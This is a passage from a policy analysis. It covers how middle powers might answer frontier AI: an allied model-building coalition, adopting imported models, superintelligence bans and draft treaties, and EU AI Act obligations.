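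Leicht proposes that the coalition use its control over the machines and memory chips that Nvidia's suppliers need. It would keep selling them to the United States in exchange for some of the finished chips. If Washington refused, members could restrict supplies or even threaten to sell some to China. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, replies that ASML has so far given the Netherlands almost no influence over American policy, because the United States can retaliate in defence, finance and trade. He would first try to combine the allies' chokepoints to win access to American models, which would save $500 billion if it worked. If it failed, the same coalition could still try to build a model. He concedes that Washington could break up either coalition by drawing its members away one at a time.

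Leicht also hopes that Washington would not take the project seriously until the chips were running. This is hard to believe, because a $500 billion fund would be buying chips by the million and hiring engineers from American laboratories. The chips would also age, so the coalition would soon need more from the United States, whose government would by then have noticed the project. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that their plan assumes continued access to American chips. A coalition-owned model would protect members from losing access to American models, but for years they would remain vulnerable to a cut-off of American chips.

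Stargate's planned capacity is nearly seven gigawatts, about the output of seven nuclear reactors, and an allied project with a similar budget might need a comparable amount. Raising the money would be easier than building in time. A financial model of data centres by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that how quickly a site gets power matters more than energy prices or tax breaks. In that model, a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. Leicht says that large data centres realistically take 18 to 24 months to build, and a country that needed four years would finish its first one as the project's money ran out. Partly for this reason, he is interested in Canada, Australia and Norway as possible hosts.

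### Finding the people

The coalition has a better chance of recruiting researchers than of obtaining chips. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers came from or worked in countries other than the United States and China. They hope that good pay, large computers and a responsible mission would bring many of these researchers home.

The figure overstates how many researchers would be available. It includes people born in France or Canada who have built careers in California, and people from countries that might never join. Citations measure influence on other academics, but a frontier laboratory needs engineers who can keep a training run going on hundreds of thousands of chips. Still, researchers can relocate faster than factories can, and Meta's trouble suggests that a coalition with a few hundred of the right people might do better than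 a richer organisation without them.

Those people would want American coding agents. Coding agents are AI systems that write and test software with little supervision. They already do much of the work at leading laboratories, and the best ones are American. Without them, Leicht expects the new laboratory to work much more slowly and fall further behind as its competitors' agents improve. Although the project is meant to free democracies from foreign AI, he suggests buying access for as long as an American company will sell it, then building a replacement as the project's first task. Open-weight Chinese agents would be the fallback.

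### Four years, several elections

Leicht expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, as chips get scarcer and the leaders pull further ahead. If his June 2026 estimate was right, the price would have reached about $600 billion by December, or $150 billion a year.

European governments have moved slowly even on much smaller plans. France, Germany and the European Commission intended to launch a "Frontier AI Initiative" in the first quarter of 2026, according to CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*. The European Future AI Initiative, which appears to be the same project renamed, launched in December with seven member countries and should open its laboratory in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

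The EFAI laboratory's first phase has a little over €1 billion, some of it in computing time and engineering help rather than cash, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. The member countries are also considering contributing 100 million hours of chip time a year, which would require only about 11,400 chips running day and night.

How much delay matters depends on when AI becomes decisive. A four-year project that began in 2027 would end in 2031. That would be too late if Amodei is right that AI smarter than almost all humans will arrive in 2026 or 2027. If such systems are decades away, a coalition could build up its chip industry first and do less rushed spending. The project makes most sense if the decisive systems arrive in the early 2030s, and nobody can be confident that they will.

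Voters would see the costs long before any benefits. Leicht doubts that any treasury would borrow some $100 billion for a project that has no clear customers and might fail because of technical problems or American pressure. In the EU, every member state must agree to changes to the long-term budget, and Brookings expects lawsuits over new common borrowing. Opponents of data centres would also have local grievances.

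His day-one payment would stop a new government from withdrawing the money, even if voters had changed their minds about one of the largest public projects their countries had ever undertaken. This is a real drawback for a plan whose supporters want democracies to control AI, although democracies accept similar limits when they sign treaties or order submarines.

Abecassis and colleagues try to make the risk easier to accept by arguing that members would gain better computing centres, useful data and more skilled researchers even if their partnership never reached the frontier. But they write that only frontier-level models would reduce the dangers of dependency and weakness. If the project fell short, members would have paid for a good research programme but would still need American models.

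### CERN and Airbus

Supporters often point out that European countries have pooled money for expensive technology before. CERN is the usual scientific example. Its members pay in proportion to their means and share machines that none could easily afford alone. ECFR hopes co-operation among national research projects could grow into a "CERN for AI".

CERN shows that governments can share a large laboratory for decades, but not that they can win a race. Discoveries in particle physics keep their value after physicists publish them, whereas a frontier model loses much of its value when a better one appears. AI developers also depend on trade secrets, which are harder to keep among many governments. Abecassis and colleagues themselves say that a partnership would have to be much faster and more agile than the precedents they cite.

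Airbus is closer to the moonshot because it was meant to catch up with an American industry. In *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan (2025) recall how European governments worked together in the 1970s to create a manufacturer that could compete with Boeing, though they use the example to argue for a different goal, publicly accountable AI. For Leicht, Airbus is a smaller case of governments accepting a long and expensive bet. The comparison also works commercially up to a point, since airlines benefit from having a second supplier and companies that distrust Washington might want a non-American model for the same reason.

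Airbus could still win orders with a late design, though, because an airliner can sell for decades, whereas users of AI can switch to a better model in an afternoon. Leicht also thinks Europe has been worse at building successful software companies than at large infrastructure projects, so he doubts that sales would cover much of the cost.

He would therefore ask treasuries to treat the model like an aircraft carrier, which nobody expects to make money. But a carrier can serve for decades, while a frontier model would need a successor within a year or so. Governments that had found $500 billion for the first four years would have to start looking for another $500 billion.

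## The case for leaving the frontier to others and adopting AI widely

A government that doubts it could keep paying to develop frontier models can withdraw for economic reasons, leaving others to build them and spending its money on putting AI to use. A Canadian finance minister, for example, might expect AI to transform the economy and still conclude that the country would gain more by helping its hospitals, mines and tax offices use American models than by training a weaker model of its own.

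In the Tony Blair Institute's *Open source AI critical for middle powers' global standing*, the researcher Guy Ward-Jackson calls national frontier models a distraction for most governments, because such a model would probably fall behind the leaders within months. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a proposal for Britain and Canada published by the defence think tank RUSI, argues that most users do not need the best model. Some weapons may have to react milliseconds faster than an enemy's, but in manufacturing, health care or shipping, a model close to the best is good enough, provided that organisations build it into their daily work.

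### What Leicht and Ball mean by adaptation

*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) makes a more ambitious version of the argument. Leicht is the analyst who estimated the cost of the allied frontier model. Dean Ball is a former White House adviser on AI and was a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank that published the report in February. He is now Head of Strategic Futures at OpenAI, according to Furman University's *AI in America*. OpenAI sells models to the kind of country he was advising.

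Leicht and Ball think AI may change human affairs more than the industrial revolution did, and that middle powers have the most to gain or lose from it. In their view, the race still open to these countries is to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies. Leicht's *What AI Summits Are For* describes the aim as being first to use AI to reform the nation state and the national economy. A tax office that gives its inspectors a chatbot has adopted AI, but to adapt in Leicht and Ball's sense, it would have to rethink how it assesses, checks and collects tax now that a machine can read every return.

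In this account, the main asset of middle powers is that they have working economies and bureaucracies to transform, which the poorest countries lack. Unlike the great powers, they also need not spend their effort on a race to build models. But the United States has a working economy and bureaucracy too, as well as the models. These assets therefore explain how Canada could adapt better than a poorer country, but do much less to explain how it could adapt better than the United States.

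Leicht would have governments begin by understanding what is coming. He finds officials outside the United States far behind in their thinking, and he wants summits to become places where they learn what developers expect and negotiate import deals, instead of drafting treaties that the great powers will ignore. *The Race Worth Winning* then sets out four problems for each government to solve:

- **Access:** which contracts, technical arrangements and institutions can guarantee a lasting supply of imported frontier AI.
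- **Public services:** how to reshape the state so that AI can improve it, and where a country might leap ahead instead of falling behind.
- **Bottlenecks:** which step in the AI economy a country could occupy that is valuable enough to protect its income.
- **Redistribution:** how to support citizens when income moves from workers to owners of capital, and from their own country to the countries that build AI.

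Leicht and Ball acknowledge that none of these has a comfortable answer. The lack of one matters most for access, because the other three plans depend on a steady supply of good models. They are more confident about the ways countries will fail, which include taking half measures, closing their borders to the technology and waiting for a sovereign solution that never arrives.

The British-Canadian proposal is narrower and easier to start. The two governments would buy AI together to get better prices, and agree on standards and testing so that companies could sell the same product in both countries. A joint defence fund would pay for systems that soldiers could use rather than open-ended studies. Canada would copy Britain's higher pay scale for technical civil servants, and a new visa would let specialists work in either country. According to the proposal, both countries have often struggled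 to turn good research into practical use, so a government that followed it would be relying on something it has done badly before.

Supporters of adoption disagree about how good the imported models must be. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht warns middle powers against settling for models that are merely good enough. He accepts that many uses may never need the best AI, but thinks the chance that some will is too high for any responsible government to give up access to it. How much a user needs the best model depends largely on whether it has a rival. A hospital can schedule its operating theatres with last year's model and still treat its patients, but a chemical company may lose customers to competitors with a better model, and a bank may lose money to an attacker who has one.

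### Ding's argument from history

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the historical case for putting adoption first. He argues that the country that pulls ahead is the one that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely, even if another country invented it. Electricity and computing improved for decades and found uses in almost every industry, so most of the gains came late, after ordinary firms had learned to use them. Ding thinks many accounts of how countries rise miss this because they concentrate on leading sectors, in which a country invents something, dominates the new industry and profits until a rival does the same with something newer.

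Adopting AI widely takes many competent people, and a few brilliant ones cannot replace them. Ding uses the term "skill infrastructure" for the schools, training programmes and professional standards that produce such people.

One of his cases is the period from about 1870 to 1914, when the United States pulled ahead across manufacturing as a whole and overtook Britain as the leading industrial economy. According to a theory of leading sectors, Germany should have taken the lead instead, because it had the most impressive new industry of the time. Its chemical companies employed outstanding researchers and made most of the world's synthetic dyes.

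Ding's explanation centers on machine tools, the powered lathes and milling machines that cut metal into parts. American gun makers had learned to cut parts so precisely that a trigger would fit any gun of the same model, and workers no longer had to file each piece by hand. Makers of sewing machines adopted the same methods, followed by makers of bicycles and cars. In the 1850s the British government sent engineers to inspect American factories and bought American machines for its own rifle works. But the United States went on to train many more mechanical engineers, partly in colleges that Congress endowed with land from 1862. Its engineers also agreed on standard sizes for screws and other parts, which made it easier for mechanics to move between industries.

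The theory is less encouraging for Canada or Germany than it looks. Ding writes about great powers, and he concludes that the United States is better placed than China to develop the skills AI requires. If he is right, America may lead in using AI as well as building it, and a middle power that adapts well would mainly pull ahead of other middle powers.

The American factories also owned their machines. No foreign government could switch off a milling machine in Connecticut, and a local workshop could build another. A Canadian company that uses an American model over the internet loses it if the supplier stops serving the company. Downloading an open-weight model is closer to buying the milling machine, which is why the Tony Blair Institute recommends such models to middle powers.

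American manufacturers had decades to train their mechanics, but AI could spread faster than any earlier technology if AI systems learn to do much of the engineers' work of fitting it into a business. A country's supply of trained people might then matter less than Ding's history suggests.

### How far adoption has got

In 2025, 37% of firms in the European Union used generative AI, compared with 36% in the United States, according to the European Investment Bank's *European firms show resilience, invest in green transition* (2025). Finland had the highest share in the EU, at 66%, according to the bank's *Finland leads Europe in generative AI adoption* (2025). By this measure, European firms have adopted generative AI about as widely as American firms, even though Europe has almost no frontier developers and the United States has most of them.

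Other surveys give very different totals. Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, found that 20% of firms with ten or more employees used some form of AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The share was 42% in Denmark and 5.2% in Romania. Eurostat put Finnish adoption at 37.8%, while a European Central Bank study covered by Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) put it above 80%.

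The survey results probably differ partly because the surveys cover firms of different sizes. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 38 per cent used Artificial Intelligence technologies in 2025* reports that 68% of firms with at least 100 employees used AI, so a survey with more large firms will find a higher share of users. The questions also differ, and a firm where one employee uses a chatbot may count as a user in one survey but not in another.

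A government can learn more from how deeply firms use AI than from how many have tried it. European Central Bank researchers surveyed about 6,000 firms in 12 euro-area countries, and only 7% described their AI use as significant. The European Investment Bank found that 81% of American firms with AI applied it to more than two activities, compared with 55% of European ones. Ding's theory is about technology spreading through ordinary business, so this gap should worry European governments even though overall use is nearly equal.

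Even firms that go further have so far gained little profit from AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), published in August, draws on 1,719 survey responses from 97 countries. According to TechRadar's *Well it's about time*, 40% of organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents (systems that carry out tasks across several steps), up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share was 22%, barely changed from the year before. Eight in ten respondents thought AI had made them personally more productive, but the share who saw any contribution to their organisation's operating profit was essentially unchanged. That share was 39% in the 2025 edition, according to CX Today's *McKinsey's State Of AI*.

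Where firms use agents matters for countries that depend on manufacturing. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of McKinsey's respondents were scaling agents in IT and 3% in manufacturing. Germany, Japan and South Korea would need agents to work in factories, where few firms anywhere have made much progress. That could be an opening for them, since nobody has a long lead, or a sign that agents are hard to use in factories.

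Gains in personal productivity may also fail to improve a company's financial results. Writing code, for example, is only one step in making a product. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it, so a team that writes code faster may just wait longer at the next step.

Supporters of adoption can reconcile all this with Ding's history, in which firms had to reorganise before they benefited from a new technology. But the figures would look much the same if AI were never going to add much to profits, and it may take years to tell the difference. In the meantime, the figures give governments a reason to spend on training and reorganisation before subsidising more licences, because access to AI is no longer the main difficulty for most large firms.

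### Remaining a customer

Leicht himself is pessimistic about countries that only buy AI. In his 80,000 Hours interview, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he predicts that by default most countries without frontier models will "capture all the risk" and very few of the benefits. One reason, according to his *Foreign Affairs* essay with Sam Winter-Levy, is that a middle power may struggle to get the best models, while its adversaries and competitors could easily use them against it.

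In *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, Leicht argues that countries that buy AI from others should sell something that AI makes more valuable. He advises each country to find a sector that AI progress depends on to have effects in the real world, and to build its economic and foreign policy around that sector. An AI system might design a better robot, for example, but someone has to make its gears and motors. If only a few Japanese companies could do that well, they could charge a good price and their government would have something to bargain with.

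This would help, but the benefit might not last. Tom Reed, who conducted the interview, points out that the United States would still have more leverage and would have a reason to build the missing industry at home, so that it no longer needed the middle power. Better AI might also make that industry easier to build.

### Profits, taxes and skills

Even a country that prospers by adopting AI from abroad might find that much of the money goes overseas. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* observes that AI revenue is expanding the American tax base, and that American voters have some influence over how their government distributes the proceeds. A translator in Lyon who loses her work to an American model can't vote in the United States or claim benefits there. France would collect less tax on wages while more people needed help.

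Adopters can reply that the seller of a tool rarely keeps all the value of using it. Suppose a German manufacturer pays €1 million a year for AI that saves it €5 million. The remaining €4 million goes to its owners, workers or customers, and Germany can tax much of it. If the savings come from dismissing staff, though, Germany loses the tax on their wages and has to pay to support them. The price also stays this low only while several developers compete for the manufacturer's business, since a sole supplier could push it towards €5 million. An adopting country therefore has a strong interest in competition among developers, including those that publish open-weight models, even if it never builds a model itself.

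Ambitious researchers may also leave for the laboratories that train the best models. Ding's history suggests that a country can do without some of them if it trains enough people to put the technology to work. Such people are in short supply. Among EU companies with 50 to 249 employees, 10.5% said they did not use AI tools mainly because they lacked technical expertise, while 5.7% gave reasons related to cost, according to Euronews (2026). The shortage was above average even in Denmark and Finland, which lead Europe in adoption. Training would address the most common obstacle, and an engineer who can run a Bavarian factory with AI has less reason to move to California than one who can train a frontier model.

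### If the supplier stops selling

After the American directive of June 2026, no government can assume that it will keep its access to frontier models. The more successfully a country adopts AI, the more harm losing that access would do. A hospital that uses a model to draft letters can go back to typing them, but one that has reorganised admissions, staffing and diagnosis around the model may no longer have enough people who know how to work without it.

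Chatham House suggests using AI from several countries so that no single government can cut off all access. Adding a second American supplier would give little protection, because a single US directive could cover both, and a Chinese supplier would bring its own risks. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting* proposes that middle powers insist on the same commercial terms as American companies. They would need leverage to do so, which means first finding a valuable bottleneck to control. Joint ownership of a frontier model would protect them better, if governments could agree to pay for it.

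A cheaper precaution is to keep an open-weight model on domestic machines and practise switching to it, although such models trail the best ones. This might be enough for a hospital, which only needs the substitute to keep its wards running until it regains access to the better model. It would be much less useful to a bank or power company if an attacker still had the better model.

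## The case for refusing to build more powerful general AI

Some scientists, campaigners and legislators think that no company or government should build the most powerful general AI, at least for now, and that a democracy should not take part. They think people would be safer without it, just as a bank whose attackers have a better model than it does would be safer if nobody had built that model. A government that withdraws on principle wants American companies to stop too, while one that withdraws to save money is content for them to continue.

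The main reason to refuse is that nobody may be able to control such systems. Because developers train a model rather than write its goals by hand, they cannot tell from its weights how it will behave in situations unlike its training. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue that developers are not on track to solve this problem before they build superintelligence. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

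These are opinions, and most of the researchers gave a lower figure. But Scher and colleagues' case doesn't depend on a majority agreeing. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify stopping, and that governments already take strict precautions against much smaller risks, for example in the nuclear industry.

If nobody can control superintelligence, it matters much less whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds it first. Max Tegmark makes this point in his reply to the "entente" strategy.

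### One state, a group or everyone

A state can refuse on its own, as a bill introduced in Britain in September 2026 proposes. The bill, from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the country. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. His government said it was not the right approach. The bill's next debate was due on 13 November, but bills that backbenchers introduce in this way seldom become law without government support.

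A group of states can refuse together and press others to join them. The same letter asked Burnham to build a "coalition of the willing" and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a treaty. Such a group could act before the United States and China agreed, but it would need a way to influence them.

The most ambitious proposal is a ban accepted by all states. This would address the worry that someone else will build the system anyway, but it requires agreement between the United States and China and a way to detect violations.

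A ban by the United States alone would still apply to most of the world's leading developers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the bill would pause work on models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. It would ban superintelligence permanently, and some people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill also calls for international agreements to stop others from building superintelligence abroad, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

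Both the House and Senate versions went to committee, and the Trump administration opposes even compulsory licences for new models. Sanders intends to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

### The statement on superintelligence

The best-known call for a ban is a one-sentence statement that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists supporters as varied as the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio,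 Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, says this is a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. That is true of the condition about scientific consensus, but the condition about public support goes further. If most people still did not want a system, it would stay illegal even after scientists had agreed it was safe.

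The institute also published an American poll in which 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, while 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not show this, because the other 95% may include people who want ordinary safety rules or have no opinion. The 64% figure is better evidence of support for a ban, though it comes from an organisation campaigning for one.

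The sentence leaves open who would enforce the prohibition, how they would detect a violation and who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. The definition of superintelligence is also unsettled. The announcement refers to AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks", while the statement's introduction, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, refers to "essentially all cognitive tasks". A regulator using the announcement's definition might have to act years earlier. Short, vague wording probably made it easier for Bannon and Rice to sign the same text, but a government could not enforce it as it stands.

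### A draft treaty

The full version of *An International Agreement* (2025) includes a draft treaty with the missing details. Its drafters would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it. They therefore limit the number of computing operations used in training:

- **Above 10²⁴ operations:** members ban the training run, apart from exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.
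- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴:** American and Chinese inspectors must be present and approve the run in writing before it starts.
- **Below 10²²:** developers need no permission.

To enforce this, members would have 120 days to bring every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so someone with a smaller, unmonitored group would struggle to train a forbidden model.

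These limits would affect far more than superintelligence. The ban starts at 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level that Schwab and colleagues use to identify a frontier developer. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the ban's threshold. People could keep using those models but could not substantially retrain them. The treaty would therefore probably stop even companies well behind the frontier, such as Mistral, from training new flagship models.

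A fixed limit would also weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, as methods improve, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations could in four years achieve what would take about 80 times as many today. The drafters would therefore also ban research into better general training methods. They admit that this is "normally a bad idea". It would also be hard to police, because governments would have to interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services to find out what thousands of specialists were working on.

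The United States and China would at first be the only members of the treaty's executive council, and each would have a veto. Other states that joined would have to follow the limits without a vote on them, although the council could invite some to its discussions and might later add members. States that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them, and could face economic sanctions. If Canada and Germany joined, they would accept limits on their companies and scientists that they could not change without Beijing's consent. Supporters can reply that Canadians and Germans already have no vote on what American developers build.

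The ban might last for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that it would sacrifice useful technology and the American lead, impose costs on industry and create powers that governments could abuse. They also say no government is ready to sign, and suggest starting with smaller steps to build trust.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, would restrict developers less. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he identifies three properties of AI systems: autonomy (acting without close supervision), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing those tasks well). He thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high levels of all three, because they could replace people altogether and lead to superintelligence.

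In his view, people can manage systems that lack one of these properties. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. A model that answers difficult questions on any subject is general and intelligent but acts only when asked. A simple personal assistant may be general and autonomous but not intelligent enough to do much harm.

Aguirre explains why a superintelligence would be different by imagining a fern trying to control General Motors. A company rule to do whatever the fern wanted would be useless, because the company acts far faster than the fern and in ways it could never follow. The comparison illustrates his conclusion but does not prove it, because humans, unlike the fern, would design what they were trying to control. Aguirre also hopes that some very carefully built general intelligence, using different methods, might have provable safety properties.

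He would discourage the dangerous combination mainly through liability, which a legislature could introduce faster than a full licensing system, with licences to follow. Developers of systems with all three properties would have to pay for any harm, even if they had not been careless, and executives could face criminal penalties. A developer could avoid this strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or had strong safety guarantees. As a further safeguard, he proposes an adjustable limit of 10²⁷ operations per model, which was more than any developer had used when he wrote and is a thousand times the draft treaty's limit.

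| Proposal | What it would forbid | Computing limit | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | Superintelligence | None | When scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it |
| Draft treaty | Superintelligence and work that leads towards it, including some research | 10²⁴ operations in training | When the danger has passed, possibly after decades |
| Aguirre | Superintelligence, and full AGI unless developers can show that it is safe | 10²⁷ operations in total | Perhaps after scientific progress and worldwide debate |
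| US bill | Superintelligence, with a pause on advanced models | 10²⁵ operations during the pause | Never for superintelligence; the pause ends once a new department has its staff and rules |

### What a country could still build

If Germany followed Aguirre's advice, it could still train systems to predict how proteins fold, recognise speech or find cracks in turbine blades. It could use a general model to draft documents while officials made the decisions. It could also combine several narrow systems with ordinary software, so that people could check each step. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the online version of Aguirre's chapter on alternatives, recommends large government programmes for safer technology, which he compares to the Apollo programme. One would develop mathematical proofs that an AI system has certain features, such as a working off-switch. Another would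 use AI to rewrite existing software so that attackers could not break into it. Both are more realistic for a European government than a $500 billion frontier model.

Aguirre admits that cures for some diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He replies that people can still enjoy the benefits of AGI later, whereas they may not survive a mistake. This is a strong argument if the danger is as great as he thinks, but patients who died during the delay would never receive those benefits. He also expects automation to displace many workers even without AGI, so governments would still have to support them.

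Aguirre wants strong restrictions on publishing powerful models because users can remove the models' safeguards. These restrictions would create a more immediate problem for middle powers such as Germany, which would find it harder to obtain the open-weight models that might keep its hospitals running if an American supplier cut off access.

Some products already on sale also come close to Aguirre's boundary. Coding agents combine some autonomy with some generality, and developers keep making them more capable. Aguirre acknowledges that improving one of the three properties tends to increase the others. A government that refused to build more powerful general AI would have to decide whether its ministries could buy it from companies in California, since those purchases would help fund the next model.

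### Biological weapons, atomic bombs and modified crops

The main objection to one country's refusal is that it lets others lead AI development. Whether "someone else will do it" morally justifies taking part is a separate question. Countries have renounced powerful technologies before, and the effects on everyone else have varied widely.

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969 and ordered the military to destroy its stocks. The United States gave up little by doing this, because it had nuclear weapons and germs were slow and unpredictable on a battlefield. Biological weapons were also easier for poorer countries to make than atomic bombs, so the United States had an interest in discouraging everyone from making them. In April 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a convention banning biological weapons.

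The convention had no inspectors, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments learned the programme's true scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, another leading scientist in the programme, recalled that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon had really ended the American programme. America's example helped to persuade many countries but did not restrain its main rival. The United States could tolerate that failure because it still had its nuclear deterrent, but if Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, a single secret project that succeeded could be fatal for everyone.

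Inspectors would have some advantages with AI that they lacked with anthrax. A small laboratory can grow a deadly microbe, but training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. *An International Agreement* says intelligence services could probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100 chips. But groups of fewer than 100 might be very difficult to find, and inspectors who found a data centre would still have to work out what its chips were doing.

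Sweden began studying atomic weapons in 1945 and by the 1960s had much of the expertise needed to build them. It gave up the option when it signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. A bomb would have taken money from the rest of the armed forces, and many members of the governing Social Democratic party opposed it. Swedish leaders also had reason to expect American help against a Soviet attack. The treaty required international inspections to check that Sweden's nuclear material stayed in civilian use.

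Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons left one fewer country with the bomb but did nothing to shrink the American and Soviet arsenals. A middle power that sincerely opposed frontier AI and refused to build it, but relied on American models for its defence, would be in a similar position.

Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops show that a large market can limit the use of a technology. The EU approved no new modified crops for several years from the late 1990s, and since 2015 its members have been able to ban farmers from growing even approved ones. Nineteen of the 28 members soon did so in all or part of their territory. European consumers lost little, because they had plenty of conventional food and many distrusted modified food. The biotechnology industry lost more, and in 2012 the German company BASF moved its plant-science headquarters to North Carolina. Enforcement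 is fairly easy because laboratories can detect modified DNA.

Farmers in the United States and Brazil kept planting modified crops, and Europe imports huge quantities of their soya for animal feed. But some African governments held back, partly because they feared losing European customers. Europe's restrictions changed some decisions abroad without stopping the technology. They also stayed in place even after the EU's own food-safety authority had assessed many individual crops favourably. A ban on superintelligence could likewise remain after scientists are satisfied that it can be lifted.

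In all three cases, the country or region that chose restraint gave up little. A country with no frontier developer would also give up little now, but the United States would give up an enormous amount.

### What refusal could achieve

Aguirre concedes that developers can usually get around a local ban by moving. A German ban on superintelligence would barely affect companies in California today, but it could matter more if the United States later passed its own ban. American developers would then look for other countries with skilled engineers and plenty of electricity, and they would have fewer options if Germany, Canada and Japan had already banned such work.

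A country can also limit what data centres on its territory run. Aguirre wants every jurisdiction that hosts AI systems to enforce his computing limits, which apply to running a model as well as training it. If Germany enforced these limits, an American company could not run a forbidden model in Frankfurt, but it might still serve German customers from a data centre elsewhere.

Britain has somewhat more AI development that it could refuse to host, because Google DeepMind does some of its research in London. Google could move that work, but not all of its researchers would want to leave. A law like Sobel's would also support British diplomats asking other countries to stop. It would cost Britain little for now, since it forbids a kind of system nobody has yet built, but for the same reason it might not impress the American or Chinese governments. A ban on buying the most powerful agents would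 be a stronger signal but much more expensive, because British companies would have to compete with foreign firms that used them.

The United States could have far more effect by refusing, since it could halt most of the leading developers at once. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might take about six months to catch up during an American pause. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they think another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

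These estimates cover the time needed to match today's best models. Superintelligence may be much further away, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Chinese developers might also slow down without newer American models to learn from, especially if Washington kept its chip controls. Or they might use the pause to take the lead, which would leave the United States with less to offer in negotiations.

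Six months would be very little time for those negotiations. The Biological Weapons Convention took more than two years after Nixon's announcement, although it dealt with weapons the United States had already decided it did not need. Aguirre thinks the American and Chinese governments must each conclude for themselves that superintelligence would be uncontrollable before a treaty can reassure them about each other. An American halt would therefore work best if Chinese leaders were already close to that conclusion.

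## The case for shaping frontier AI through law, testing, diplomacy and supply chains

A treaty to stop superintelligence would have to wait until the United States and China both wanted one. In the meantime, other governments can try the less ambitious task of changing how companies test, release and monitor the models they are already building. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, gave a reason for trying in September 2026. He told the news agency NTB that the government would have intervened if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026).

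Norway can intervene in its own arms industry through licensing. It has no such authority over an AI developer in California, so it has to offer or withhold something that the developer or the American government wants.

### Conditions of sale in the European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that sells a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever it trained the model. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to keep technical documentation, explain each model's abilities and limits to businesses that build on it, adopt a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Most open-weight models are exempt from the duties to document and explain.

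The Act adds heavier duties for models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations does so. That is a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. The developer must test such a model, including by attacking it as a hostile user might, and reduce any serious risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model's weights from theft. A code of practice sets out how to do this, and companies that sign it can show more easily that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

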